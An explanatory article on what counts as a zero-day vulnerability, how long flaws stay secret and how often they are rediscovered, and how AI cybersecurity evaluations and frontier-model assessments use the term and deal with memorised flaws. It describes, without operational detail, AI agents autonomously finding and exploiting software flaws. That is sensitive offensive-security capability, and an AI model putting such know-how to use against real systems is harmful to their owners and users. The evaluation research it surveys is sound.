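# Zero-day vulnerabilities as a test of AI security capability: what they are, why they cannot be memorised, and what such tests can show

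## What is a zero-day vulnerability?

A zero-day vulnerability is a security flaw in software or hardware that the people who could fix it don't know about, or that has no fix yet. Definitions differ on which of these conditions matters, and some add another. Attackers value zero-days because they work even against owners who install every update. Stuxnet, a computer worm that was discovered in 2010 and damaged Iran's nuclear programme, used four of them. But many attacks, perhaps most, use flaws that are already public.

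People who test AI models also want zero-days, because a language model may "find" a famous flaw by repeating what somebody wrote about it. It can't do this if nobody had described the flaw when its developer gathered the training data.

### Bugs, exploits and fixes

A bug is any mistake in a program. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, cites an estimate of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code, falling to a tenth or a hundredth of that after thorough review. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break the security of a system, and only some bugs are vulnerabilities. For example, suppose a program that opens pictures sets aside memory based on the width recorded in each file. If the program doesn't check the recorded width against the real one, an attacker can send a picture whose recorded width is too small, and the program will write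 the surplus data over whatever lies next in memory.

An exploit is code or input that uses such a flaw to achieve an attacker's aim, for instance by arranging the surplus data so that the computer runs the attacker's commands. A proof of concept only shows that the flaw is real, for instance with a picture that crashes the program. Turning a flaw into a working exploit can take anywhere from a day to years. In the collection that Ablon and Bogart studied, the median time was 22 days and the longest was 955, while 14 per cent of the entries never developed beyond a proof of concept.

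A patch, or fix, is a change to the code that removes the flaw. It protects only the machines on which someone has installed it. An n-day is a flaw that is public, and usually has a patch, but is still present on machines that nobody has updated. The n stands for the number of days since disclosure.

Many publicly known vulnerabilities have a number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, and each entry is called a CVE. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that could leak websites' private keys, is CVE-2014-0160. The catalogue has large gaps. Experts told Ablon and Bogart that another database held 80 to 90 per cent of all known vulnerabilities, and that the CVE catalogue held about half of those. That would mean more than half of publicly known vulnerabilities had no CVE entry in the mid-2010s. Entries can also be wrong about what a flaw does.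 One described a flaw as a way to knock a system out of service, while a group of researchers was privately using the same flaw to gain higher privileges on the system.

Some people who find a new flaw follow coordinated disclosure, which means they report it privately to the maintainer and publish it only after a fix is released or a deadline, commonly 90 days, has passed. Others publish it immediately, and some sell it to a government or a criminal group and never tell the maintainer.

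An AI model's training corpus is the text and code it learned from. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, the corpus contains little or nothing. A scaffold is the program around the model that gives it prompts, repeated attempts and tools, such as a way to compile and run code.

### Where the word comes from, and what officials mean by it

"Zero-day" originally referred to the number of days since a program's public release. Zero-day software was software that someone had obtained before release by breaking into the developer's computer. The term later came to describe the vulnerabilities that made such break-ins possible, and the number came to mean how many days the vendor had had to fix the flaw. Taken literally, this means that a flaw stops being a zero-day one day after the vendor learns of it, even if no fix exists. Today's official definitions are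 less strict, in different ways.

NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits a "previously unknown hardware, firmware, or software vulnerability". The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which the US Congress set up to develop a cyber defence strategy, used a broader definition in its 2020 final report, in which the flaw may be "unknown or undisclosed", as reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*. The *COV ITRM Glossary* from VITA, Virginia's state IT agency, is broader still. It counts a threat as zero-day if it targets vulnerabilities that are "unknown to others", that nobody has disclosed to the vendor, or "for which no security fix is available".

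Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hacking campaigns, publishes a yearly count of zero-days. Its review of 2025, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts a flaw if attackers exploited it in the wild, meaning against real targets, before a patch was publicly available. The count includes a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite that attackers were exploiting to extort the software's users by 9 August 2025, weeks before there was a patch.

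Using this rule, the group counted 90 zero-days in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. An older figure of 75 for 2024, from Google's previous annual review, is still in circulation. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) repeats it, along with a figure of 98 for 2023. Both counts have since risen, presumably because evidence of past attacks keeps surfacing, which Charrier and colleagues give as a reason their numbers may change.

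Even a revised count covers only the attacks that somebody noticed. Routers and security appliances at the edge of a network mostly lack software that detects intrusions, and Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 cases on such devices is too low. Browsers made up less than a tenth of the 2025 total, which may mean that browsers have become safer or that attackers have become better at hiding; Charrier and colleagues allow for both. The count can also rise without more attacks, since breaking into a well-defended phone may now take a chain of three or more flaws, and each counts as a separate zero-day. All 90 zero-days in the count had patches by the time of writing, so it includes no flaws that were still unpatched.

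These definitions depend on different facts: who is unaware of the flaw, whether a fix exists, and whether attackers already use it. The first is the hardest to define. An attacker must know about the flaw to exploit it, so "unknown" has to mean unknown to somebody in particular, and it is unclear from NIST's definition whether that is the vendor or the public.

Ablon and Bogart avoid the problem by defining a zero-day as a vulnerability for which nobody has publicly released a fix. Oddly, this means that even a well-known flaw can stay a zero-day forever if it is in a product that its maker has abandoned.

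Some definitions require that attackers have used the flaw. Under the other definitions, a flaw is a zero-day only for a time, but Google permanently counts any flaw that attackers exploited before it was patched. It does not count a flaw that an intelligence agency holds but never uses. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a Harvard study, also describes zero-days as flaws that attackers use, but the attack must come before the vendor learns of the flaw. An attack after the vendor is told but before the patch would therefore count under Google's definition but not under the study's.

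### One flaw on seven dates

A single case makes the disagreements easier to see. Suppose the missing width check is in an open-source picture library, whose code anyone can read, and that it has the history below. The dates are invented.

| Date and event | "Previously unknown" | "Unknown or undisclosed" | Unknown, undisclosed to the vendor, or without a fix | No fix publicly released | Exploited before a public patch, if the first attack comes that day | Publicly undescribed |
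|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2021: a programmer writes the faulty code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No attack possible yet | Yes |
| 14 June 2023: a firm that sells exploits finds the flaw and tells no one outside | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8 January 2024: an independent researcher finds it too and reports it to the maintainer | Only if it means unknown to the public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
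| 2 February 2024: the maintainer corrects the public source code | Only if it means unknown to the public | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| 20 February 2024: a new version with the fix comes out | Only if it means unknown to the public | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 5 March 2024: an advisory and a CVE entry appear | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 12 August 2024: a hospital installs the new version | No | No | No | No | No | No |

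The definitions largely agree up to January 2024, except that Google's group would count the vulnerability only if somebody had exploited it. They diverge when the maintainer opens the researcher's report, because the vendor then knows about the flaw. It stops being a zero-day at that point under the old count of days and under Herr and colleagues' definition, but it remains one for about another six weeks under any definition that depends on a fix.

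On 2 February the maintainer puts the corrected code into the public repository with a short note, such as "check width before copying", but no advisory (a public notice that this was a security problem). The fix is then available only to users skilled enough to build the library from the corrected source. Everyone else has to wait for the release on the 20th, and even then they see an ordinary new version and have no particular reason to hurry. Meanwhile, anybody who reads the changed lines can tell which check was missing and work back to the flaw.

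From 2 February to 5 March, only people who read the code can learn of the flaw. Under the Solarium Commission's wording, it arguably remains a zero-day for this whole period because nobody has disclosed it, even though the fix is available to any user for the last two weeks. Ablon and Bogart put flaws that a vendor has patched but not disclosed in a separate category, which they say other writers on vulnerabilities often overlook.

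The definition in the last column of the table is not an official one. A flaw is publicly undescribed at a given date if no public text, report or fix exists at that date. One expert whom Ablon and Bogart consulted suggested a similar phrase, "a vulnerability previously undescribed in literature", as a less emotive alternative to the usual terms "live" and "dead". In the invented case, the flaw stops being publicly undescribed on 2 February, when the source code is changed, though it still meets some official definitions of a zero-day. Public undescribedness is the definition that matters for testing a model's memory, because a training corpus that includes code from that month may contain the fix.

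After 5 March, the flaw is an n-day on every machine without the new version. The hospital is open to attack for five months through a flaw listed in a public catalogue, which no definition of a zero-day covers.

### How long flaws stay secret

Some real firms keep the flaws they find secret, as the firm in the June 2023 example did, and one of them gave RAND access to its records. Ablon and Bogart call it BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments use its products. The data cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and leave out another 20 or 30 that were too sensitive to share.

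Three analysts examined the code and notes to establish when BUSBY had found each underlying flaw. They then searched the web, mailing lists and vulnerability databases for signs that the flaw had become public. The search took 30 to 45 minutes per flaw. The analysts had planned to sort the flaws into alive (publicly unknown) and dead (publicly known), but these categories proved too crude, so the study used seven classes.

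| Class | What had become of the flaw by March 2016 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Living | Publicly unknown, in a product that its vendor still maintains | 66 |
| Immortal | Publicly unknown, in a product that nobody maintains any more | 13 |
| Security patch | An outsider found it, and an advisory or patch came out | 69 |
| Publicly shared | An outsider described it on a mailing list, in a blog or in a book, with no advisory | 6 |
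| Killed by BUSBY | BUSBY itself made it public | 8 |
| Code refactor | A rewrite removed it from newer versions without anyone having recognised it | 21 |
| Uncertain | The searches did not settle the matter | 24 |

The smaller classes show that looking up a flaw cannot always establish its status. The people who posted the six "publicly shared" flaws did not always realise that they were describing a security problem, so a search for advisories would miss them. The 21 flaws removed when code was rewritten can still be exploited in older versions. A flaw can also be patched in one product but remain in another. Microsoft had long since patched a flaw in a piece of its code, but another company's product contained the same code, and the flaw was still present there and publicly unknown.

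The average life was 6.9 years, measured from when BUSBY found the flaw, which already existed by then, to when an outsider made it public. Only 127 of the 207 exploits had dates good enough for the calculation. Many flaws were still not public when the data ended, so the figure is an estimate from a statistical model of survival, with a range of 5.39 to 8.84 years. That range must be the uncertainty of the average. Ablon and Bogart present it as the likely life of "any given exploit", which cannot be right, because by their own figures a quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

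No feature of a flaw, such as its platform or whether the source code was open, was reliably linked to a long or short life. However, the data included so few deaths that a real pattern could easily have been missed. Exploits from outside sellers did have much shorter lives, 1.4 years on average, perhaps because more people knew about them from the start.

### How often two people find the same flaw

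Ablon and Bogart also measured how often outsiders found vulnerabilities that BUSBY already had. They divided the fourteen years into intervals and calculated the share of the stockpile that outsiders had found and published by the end of each one. The median share was 5.76 per cent for one-year intervals, reported as 5.7 in the study's headline finding, and 0.87 per cent for 90-day intervals. The share was 40 per cent when the whole period was treated as a single interval. The yearly figure has a standard deviation of 6.79, larger than the figure itself, so 5.7 per cent is a poor guide to any particular year.

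The estimate is also low because it counts only public discoveries. A foreign intelligence service that found one of BUSBY's flaws would also have kept it secret, so the data would not include that discovery. Ablon and Bogart wanted the records of such a group but could not get them, so they used public discoveries as a stand-in. They call the assumption behind this substitution weak and treat the result as a lower bound.

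Herr and colleagues studied the question from the vendors' side and found higher rates. They collected 2,679 records of vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, and looked for those that at least two independent parties had reported. The share was 12.7 per cent overall, 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14.0 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. The figure for OpenSSL was 3.5 per cent, but it means very little because it is based on two duplicates among 57 records. Earlier estimates had ranged from about 1 to 9 per cent.

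The first version of the study relied on the label "duplicate" in Chrome's bug database, but many of these duplicates turned out to be the same flaw reported twice by Google's automatic testing tool or by one person. Removing them, and tightening the rules for Firefox, lowered the figures for both browsers by about three percentage points.

The true rate does not necessarily lie between 5.7 and 12.7 per cent, because the two figures are shares of different things over different periods. Herr and colleagues could see a second discovery only between the first report and the patch, since hardly anyone reports a flaw after the patch is out. That window is often far shorter than a year. The gap between the studies widens when they are compared over similar periods. In Chrome, 6.9 per cent of the flaws had a second reporter within a month, while outsiders published 0.87 per cent of BUSBY's stockpile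 in a typical 90 days.

Who was looking for the bugs probably explains a good part of the difference. Many people hunt for bugs in Chrome and Android, some of them for Google's rewards, and they often use similar or identical tools, which tend to find the same bugs. BUSBY's people wanted flaws that would stay private. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws from the public bug hunters, and point out that automatic testing and manual code review often find different things. Herr and colleagues also attribute much of the difference to data and method.

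How hard a flaw is to find must also affect how often it is rediscovered. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for bug hunters, gave Herr and colleagues figures from its own records showing that a second person found the most severe flaws 16.9 per cent of the time and the next most severe 28.1 per cent of the time. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a later study of the reward programmes for Firefox and Chromium (the open-source project behind Chrome), uses the probability of rediscovery to estimate how hard a flaw is to find.

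These figures give no single rate of rediscovery that can be applied to other software, and the records behind them are patchy. Heartbleed, one of the best-known double discoveries, lay in OpenSSL for years until a Google researcher and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently within days of each other. Herr and colleagues did not count it as a duplicate because OpenSSL's own page credits only the Google researcher.

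A flaw that is unknown to the vendor may still be known to others. In 2016, 79 of the flaws in the RAND data were not publicly known, but BUSBY had all of them on file. Ablon and Bogart heard of roughly two dozen companies that sold exploits to the United States and its allies, and one group of developers estimated that half of the exploits it made went unused. Little is publicly known about government stockpiles. When a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits from the US National Security Agency, one of the five serious vulnerabilities in the leak had already been found by someone else. Herr and colleagues mention the resulting figure of 20 per cent but advise scepticism, because nobody knows what share of the agency's stock those five were.

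Private knowledge of this kind leaves no public text for a model to learn from, so a flaw in a secret stockpile can still be publicly undescribed. But the person or machine that reports the flaw may not be the first to find it. In January 2024, the maintainer of the picture library would have called the flaw new in good faith, although the firm had already known about it for almost seven months.

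## What do AI evaluations mean when they call a flaw a zero-day?

People who test AI models use "zero-day" in three ways. Some mean a flaw that nobody has publicly described. Some mean a flaw that became public only after the model's knowledge cutoff. Others use the word for a flaw that may have been public for years, as long as they don't tell the agent about it. (An agent is a model that a scaffold allows to act, for instance by running commands or opening web pages.)

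Only the first use matches what security people ordinarily mean. Suppose someone tests a model on the old version of the invented picture library in September 2024. The maintainer released a fix in February and the CVE entry appeared in March, so for defenders the flaw is an n-day. But if the model's cutoff is 31 January 2024, the tester can call the flaw a zero-day because the entry appeared after the cutoff. If the agent's instructions also leave out the entry, the tester has a second reason to use the term.

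In the looser uses of the term, leaving out the description shows whether an agent can find a flaw without a hint, and choosing recent flaws is an attempt to rule out memory as well. But a reader who sees only the word "zero-day" may think the model discovered a new flaw.

### Flaws published after the cutoff

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), a group at the University of Illinois tried a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws. It exploited 87 per cent of them when it had the CVE description and 7 per cent when it didn't. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, from the same group, then asked whether several agents working together could manage without the description. (Other papers cite the first version of this work as Fang and colleagues.)

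The researchers collected 14 medium- to critical-severity flaws in open-source web software. The CVE entries were dated from 1 February to 24 May 2024, after the stated cutoff of the GPT-4 version the researchers used. They kept only flaws that they could exploit by hand and for which success was easy to judge. They attacked their own isolated copies of the software to avoid harming real users.

A planning agent explored each website and decided what to try. A manager agent passed the work to specialists, each built for one kind of attack, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. The specialists had a browser, other tools and five or six documents about their kind of attack. The researchers didn't tell them what the flaw was, but gave them whatever an attack required, such as a user account. The researchers also checked by hand that the agents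 hadn't looked the flaws up with a search engine.

The team exploited 42 per cent of the flaws (about six of the fourteen) in at least one of five attempts, and 18 per cent of single attempts succeeded. In five attempts, a single GPT-4 agent without the description exploited half as many flaws as the team, while one with the description exploited about 1.8 times as many as the team. Two ordinary vulnerability scanners exploited none.

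Zhu and colleagues define a zero-day in their abstract as a flaw unknown to the agent, and later in the paper as one unknown to whoever deploys the system. Under either definition the flaw can be publicly known, and all fourteen flaws were in a public catalogue. Yet *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the result as the exploitation of "unpublished, previously unknown vulnerabilities". The experiment came closest to that when an agent attacking a program for managing websites accidentally exploited a flaw other than the one in the CVE entry, by planting a malicious script through the page for writing posts. It is unclear whether anyone had described that second flaw before.

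### Flaws that the agent isn't told about

An overlapping group of researchers built a larger test, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), which doesn't use the cutoff. They took 40 flaws in free and open-source web applications from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which describes and rates CVEs. The entries date from 1 May to 14 June 2024, and every flaw has a severity of at least 9 out of 10. The researchers left out flaws that they couldn't reproduce or that depended on one platform, such as Windows. They needed between 5 and 24 hours to set up and exploit each flaw.

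Each flaw is tested in two settings. In the "zero-day" setting, the agent gets the application's web address and a list of eight acceptable outcomes, such as logging in as the administrator or copying a secret database table. In the "one-day" setting, it also gets the vulnerability database's short description of the flaw. For one WordPress add-on, the description explains that several functions lack a permission check, so an attacker without an account can add, change or delete data, but it doesn't give the address of the page to attack. The two settings differ only in whether the prompt includes this description. The software, the flaw and the public record are the same in both.

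Even when an agent isn't told about a flaw, its underlying model may have been trained on text describing it. The original test used a version of GPT-4o with the date 20 November 2024 in its name, five months after the last entry. For newer models, the entries, the fixes and the test's public data and code have had even more time to enter the training data.

The original scores are low, but the published figures for them differ. Zhu and colleagues' results and conclusion give a best score of 13 per cent in the zero-day setting and 25 per cent in the one-day setting, but their introduction gives the 13 per cent as the one-day score. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper on hacking agents, lists the higher of the original results as 10 per cent for zero-day and 12.5 per cent for one-day. The 12.5 per cent, which is five flaws out of forty, rounds to 13 and so matches the introduction. The zero-day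 score was therefore around a tenth, but the one-day score is too uncertain to tell how much the description helped.

By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 90 per cent, according to the same list in *CyberEvolver*. In its system card for GPT-5.6 (the developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards), OpenAI says it runs CVE-Bench in the zero-day setting and withholds the applications' source code. It used only 34 of the 40 tasks because of technical problems with the other six. The GPT-5.6 models did slightly better than their predecessors, and OpenAI has since retired the test because scores were too close to the maximum to be informative.

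Much of the rise from a tenth to nine tenths must reflect better models and agents. Some of it could come from memory, but the scores alone don't show how much. The grading is also a reason for caution, because OpenAI used version 1.0 of the test. A later audit found problems with the validity of that version's design, which the test's makers addressed in version 2.0.

### Why a cutoff date is a weak guarantee

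Choosing flaws by date protects against memorisation better than leaving out the description does, but it can fail even when the evaluator reads every date correctly. Suppose an evaluator wants to test a model with a stated cutoff of 15 February 2024 on the flaw in the picture library. The CVE entry appeared on 5 March, so the flaw seems safe to use. But the corrected code had been in the public repository since 2 February. If the training data includes the repository as it stood at the cutoff, it contains the check that the old version lacks, and perhaps also the record of the change, with the old and new lines next to each other. The model could then notice that the check is missing from the old version because it has seen the corrected code, even if it has never read anything about a vulnerability.

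The evaluator in this example should have used 2 February, the date of the first public trace. For a real flaw, that trace could also be a bug report or a mailing list discussion. Finding it takes more work than looking up a date in a catalogue.

A CVE entry can come out months after somebody learns of the flaw. Two of the WordPress flaws in CVE-Bench have numbers that begin with CVE-2023, but their entries came out on 17 May 2024. The year in a CVE number is the year in which somebody reserved the number or made the flaw public, so somebody knew about these flaws at least four and a half months before their entries appeared. That doesn't prove that a fix was public in 2023, but an evaluator who looks only at the publication date can't tell whether one was.

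The test of agent teams has a milder form of the same weakness. The name of the GPT-4 version, gpt-4-0125-preview, suggests that OpenAI finished it around 25 January 2024, a week before the first of the fourteen entries, so the model almost certainly had not read them. But it could have read earlier fixes or bug reports, and Zhu and colleagues give dates for the entries but not for the fixes.

The cutoff date is also imprecise. It usually refers to the text and code that a model learns from first. Developers then train the model further, often for months, on conversations, programming tasks and other material that may be newer. They may also update a model without changing its name. Many developers give only a month for the cutoff and don't explain which stages of training it covers, or whether the model saw no later material or just a little. People outside the company can't inspect the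 training data to check.

An evaluator can allow for some of this by leaving several months between the cutoff and the flaw's first public trace. If no one has publicly described the flaw by the day of the test, the cutoff does not matter, whichever stages of training it covers.

### What OpenAI's "Critical" level requires

The meaning of "zero-day" affects policy because AI companies use the term in their safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each one requires. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many important real-world systems that are hardened, meaning that they have extra defences against attack. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out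 new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The condition doesn't specify who must be unaware of the flaw. As CVE-Bench uses "zero-day", GPT-5.3-Codex had already exploited most of a set of critical zero-days by February 2026, though not in hardened systems. OpenAI evidently didn't read its own condition this way, since it rated the model one level lower, at "High", and treated CVE-Bench as a test for that level.

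OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical. It explains that threshold in terms of "previously unknown security flaws", which suggests the strict sense of "zero-day". The evidence, presented there and in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), mixes several kinds of flaw. In the table, V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and GPT-5.6 Sol is the earlier model that OpenAI used for comparison.

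| Test | Flaws | Sense of "zero-day" | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8 | None, these are n-days | 100 per cent |
| ExploitBench, internal version | 20 V8 flaws disclosed more recently | Published after the cutoff | Far more attacks that ran the attacker's code than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Sandbox Bench | Flaws in 22 pieces of software resembling parts of OpenAI's own systems | Publicly undescribed, except for one | 10 of 22, against 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
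| Tests supervised by OpenAI's experts | Whatever the model could find in a browser and an operating system | Previously unknown | A working exploit for each |
| FrontierCyber, run by the security firm Irregular | Flaws in real software and hardware | Previously unknown in some cases | 86 of 226, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is weak evidence, as OpenAI acknowledges. In one task, Astra received the description and fix for a flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used that one to take control. OpenAI built the internal version because of such contamination. If that version keeps the original set-up, however, the agent still gets a description of the flaw and its fix, so the test measures how well a model turns a known flaw into an attack. Astra did find and use two previously unknown flaws, which the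 test did not require.

The tests under expert supervision come closest to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's staff gave Astra a goal, the source code and common research tools, but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. The model had web access and could run up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours, it had an exploit that broke out of the browser's protections. When the experts then found that this build lacked some of the defences in the public release, they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, it took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

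Web access complicates the claim that these flaws were unknown, since an agent can look up something published the day before. For the operating system, OpenAI says the flaws were in the latest source code, so there was probably no public fix to copy. For the browser, it mentions only the official stable release. A fix can sit in a public repository before any release contains it, as the picture library's fix did for 18 days. OpenAI reported its findings to the maintainers, who could recognise a flaw they had already fixed, but it is withholding the product names while systems may remain unpatched.

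If OpenAI is right that the flaws were new, Astra found zero-days in the ordinary security sense. It's harder to judge whether it found them in "many" hardened systems. The detailed results cover one browser and one operating system. Irregular saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's "Elite" class. Irregular may define "fully hardened" more strictly than OpenAI does, or may have given the model less time.

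Finding new flaws had not been enough for the Critical rating before. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could also find and exploit serious zero-days in several real systems. OpenAI nevertheless rated that model High, because it hadn't produced a working exploit of critical severity against any of the hardened software in a standard configuration. In an earlier post on its safeguards, OpenAI had described High partly in terms of "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems". OpenAI therefore uses "zero-day" in describing both levels, which differ in how many systems a model can break into, how well defended those systems are, and how much help the model needs.

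### Anthropic's two definitions

Anthropic defined zero-days in two ways on 7 April 2026, when it announced its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines them as "bugs that were not previously known to exist". In announcing Project Glasswing, a programme that uses the model to secure important software, Anthropic described them as flaws "previously unknown to the software's developers".

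Both are closer to ordinary security usage than a definition based on a cutoff or a prompt. Carlini and colleagues chose zero-days because a model may remember the solution to a known flaw, but a zero-day can't have been in the training corpus, so "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine". They also ran the model in a container without internet access so it couldn't look anything up.

Their own definition supports this argument, but no one can check whether a flaw meets it, because an exploit seller may already know of the flaw in secret, as in the picture library example. Such a flaw is not a zero-day by this definition, even though a model couldn't have memorised it.

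The definition in the Glasswing announcement is easier to check, because the developers can say whether they knew about the flaw. But it doesn't rule out memorisation. Outsiders sometimes describe a flaw in public without an advisory, as happened with six of the flaws in the RAND data. If the developers missed such a description, the flaw would still count as a zero-day under this definition, even though the description could have been in a model's training data.

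## How can a model solve a known vulnerability from memory?

Once a flaw is public, people write about it, and any of that writing can end up in a training corpus. A model trained on it may be able to skip some of the work that a test should measure. This problem is called contamination, and it occurs when the training corpus contains the test's questions or answers, or texts that reveal the answers. A model can benefit from such a text without repeating it word for word.

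### What a public flaw leaves behind

By the end of 2024, the flaw in the invented picture library could have left six kinds of trace.

| Public trace | What it might contain | Work it could save |
|---|---|---|
| CVE entry | The affected versions, and a sentence explaining that a false width lets an attacker overwrite memory | Deciding which part of the library to examine and what kind of mistake to look for |
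| Fix | The old and new lines, including the added width check | Finding the faulty line |
| Test added with the fix | A small picture that crashes the old version | Building a proof of concept |
| Write-up | An account of what lies next to the overwritten memory and how an attacker can use it | Planning the attack |
| Exploit code | A working attack | Nearly everything |
| Later discussion | Corrections, other affected products, and settings under which the exploit fails | Debugging the exploit and adapting it to another machine |

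Few real flaws leave all six. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from public flaws in C and C++ programs. It cites research that found public exploit code for only 4.2 per cent of 75,807 CVEs within a year. It also cites other work in which nearly 40 per cent of disclosures had no working proof of concept or needed manual repair, and hundreds of the proofs of concept on the code-hosting site GitHub were malicious or fake. For most flaws, then, a model is more likely to remember where the mistake was than a finished attack. Bug reports help show where the mistake is. Those in SEC-bench average 921 words and typically include a call stack, which lists the functions that were running when the program crashed.

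A model can use such material in three ways. It can reproduce the published fix or exploit more or less verbatim. It can recall only the location of the flaw, for example that the picture library once had a problem in the function that reads widths, and open that file first. Or it can recall how somebody used the flaw to take control of a machine, and write its own code along the same lines.

Verbatim recall is the easiest kind to catch, because an evaluator can compare the model's output with the published text. If the model remembers only where the vulnerability is, the evaluator has almost nothing to compare. The model opens the right file early, as a good researcher might, and everything it does afterwards may be real analysis.

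How much a model gains from remembering a vulnerability also depends on what information the test provides. SEC-bench provides a description of the flaw and details of the crash, so remembering the flaw's location saves little searching. The "zero-day" setting of CVE-Bench gives the agent no description, so the same memory could save most of the search.

### When a model mentions what it remembers

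The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), all reported in 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of the attempts succeeded. In a footnote, apparently about the same exercise, Carlini and colleagues report that the model referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases, including CVE-2024-1086.

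The model started with a CVE number and a reference to the fix, which gave it the flaw's location. A walkthrough would have supplied the method. If Carlini and colleagues ran these attempts offline, like their searches for new flaws, the model could not have looked the walkthroughs up, so they must have come from its training data.

Carlini and colleagues doubt that memory explains the exploits they describe in detail, because the model wrote equally sophisticated ones for new flaws. That's a reasonable argument that the model can do such work without a walkthrough, but it doesn't show that the model worked without one in any particular case. Readers also couldn't make the comparison themselves, because most of the exploits for new flaws were still secret when the post came out. The few mentions of walkthroughs give only a minimum for how often the model used them, since a model can use a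 walkthrough without naming it.

Similarly, GPT-6 Astra recalled CVE-2024-0517 in ExploitBench, although the task involved a different flaw. Removing the description of the assigned flaw from the training corpus would not have prevented this.

*Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of whether agents can weed out false alarms from code-scanning tools, looked for such mentions systematically. None of its 15,636 transcripts from the OWASP Benchmark, a public collection of Java test cases, contained a claim to have seen the material before. In another check, three models saw only the names of the test cases, such as "BenchmarkTest00171", and had to guess which ones contained a flaw. They were right between 49.8 and 51.6 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

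The models therefore hadn't memorised the answers by case number. But a model might still recognise a program from its code, and neither check would detect that.

### Older flaws against newer ones

If memory helps, a model should do better on flaws from before its cutoff than on similar flaws from after it. Lee and colleagues tested this with 15 flaws on each side of the cutoff, asking models to write an input that triggers the flaw and to fix the code. They used GPT-4o (cutoff September 2023) and Claude 3 Haiku (cutoff August 2023) because early cutoffs left more newer flaws to choose from. Both models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

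| Task and model | Older flaws solved | Newer flaws solved |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept, GPT-4o | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Proof of concept, Claude 3 Haiku | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Fix, GPT-4o | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Fix, Claude 3 Haiku | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

Lee and colleagues report these results as percentages, with gaps of 6.7 points in both directions, each equal to a single flaw. When they ran another model five times on a larger set, its success rate had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, so a gap of 6.7 points could easily be chance. They found no significant difference (p = 0.27) using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results. It is unclear what the pairs were, since a flaw from before the cutoff has no natural match among those after it.

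Fisher's exact test suits two unpaired groups better. It gives the probability, p, of a split at least this uneven if the cutoff made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. With groups of 15, only a large difference is significant. If one group scores 5, a higher score in the other group is significant only if it is at least 12 (p = 0.025), since a score of 11 gives p = 0.066.

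Memorisation would lower the newer group's score, though, and the test is no more sensitive in that direction. GPT-4o fixed five of the older flaws. If it had fixed only one of the newer ones, most people would suspect memorisation, but p would still be 0.17. Only a score of zero would have been significant (p = 0.042).

If remembering a flaw doubled the chance of fixing it, from one in three to two in three, a comparison with 15 flaws in each group would give a statistically significant result only about 29 per cent of the time. Detecting that effect four times out of five would take roughly 40 flaws in each. The proof-of-concept results are even less informative, because the models solved almost nothing in either group.

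So the SEC-bench comparison is compatible with either no memorisation or quite a lot of it. A smaller problem is that Lee and colleagues sorted the flaws by the date their CVE numbers were reserved, so some of the "older" flaws may not have been public at the cutoff.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *PentestEval*, testing nine models on the stages of a penetration test, an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses in a system. Their 12 web systems contained 208 flaws with CVE entries and 83 weaknesses without one, such as weak passwords and bad settings. For each model, they put the CVEs from before its cutoff in one group and everything else in the other. They concluded that the models had no consistent or substantial advantage on the first group.

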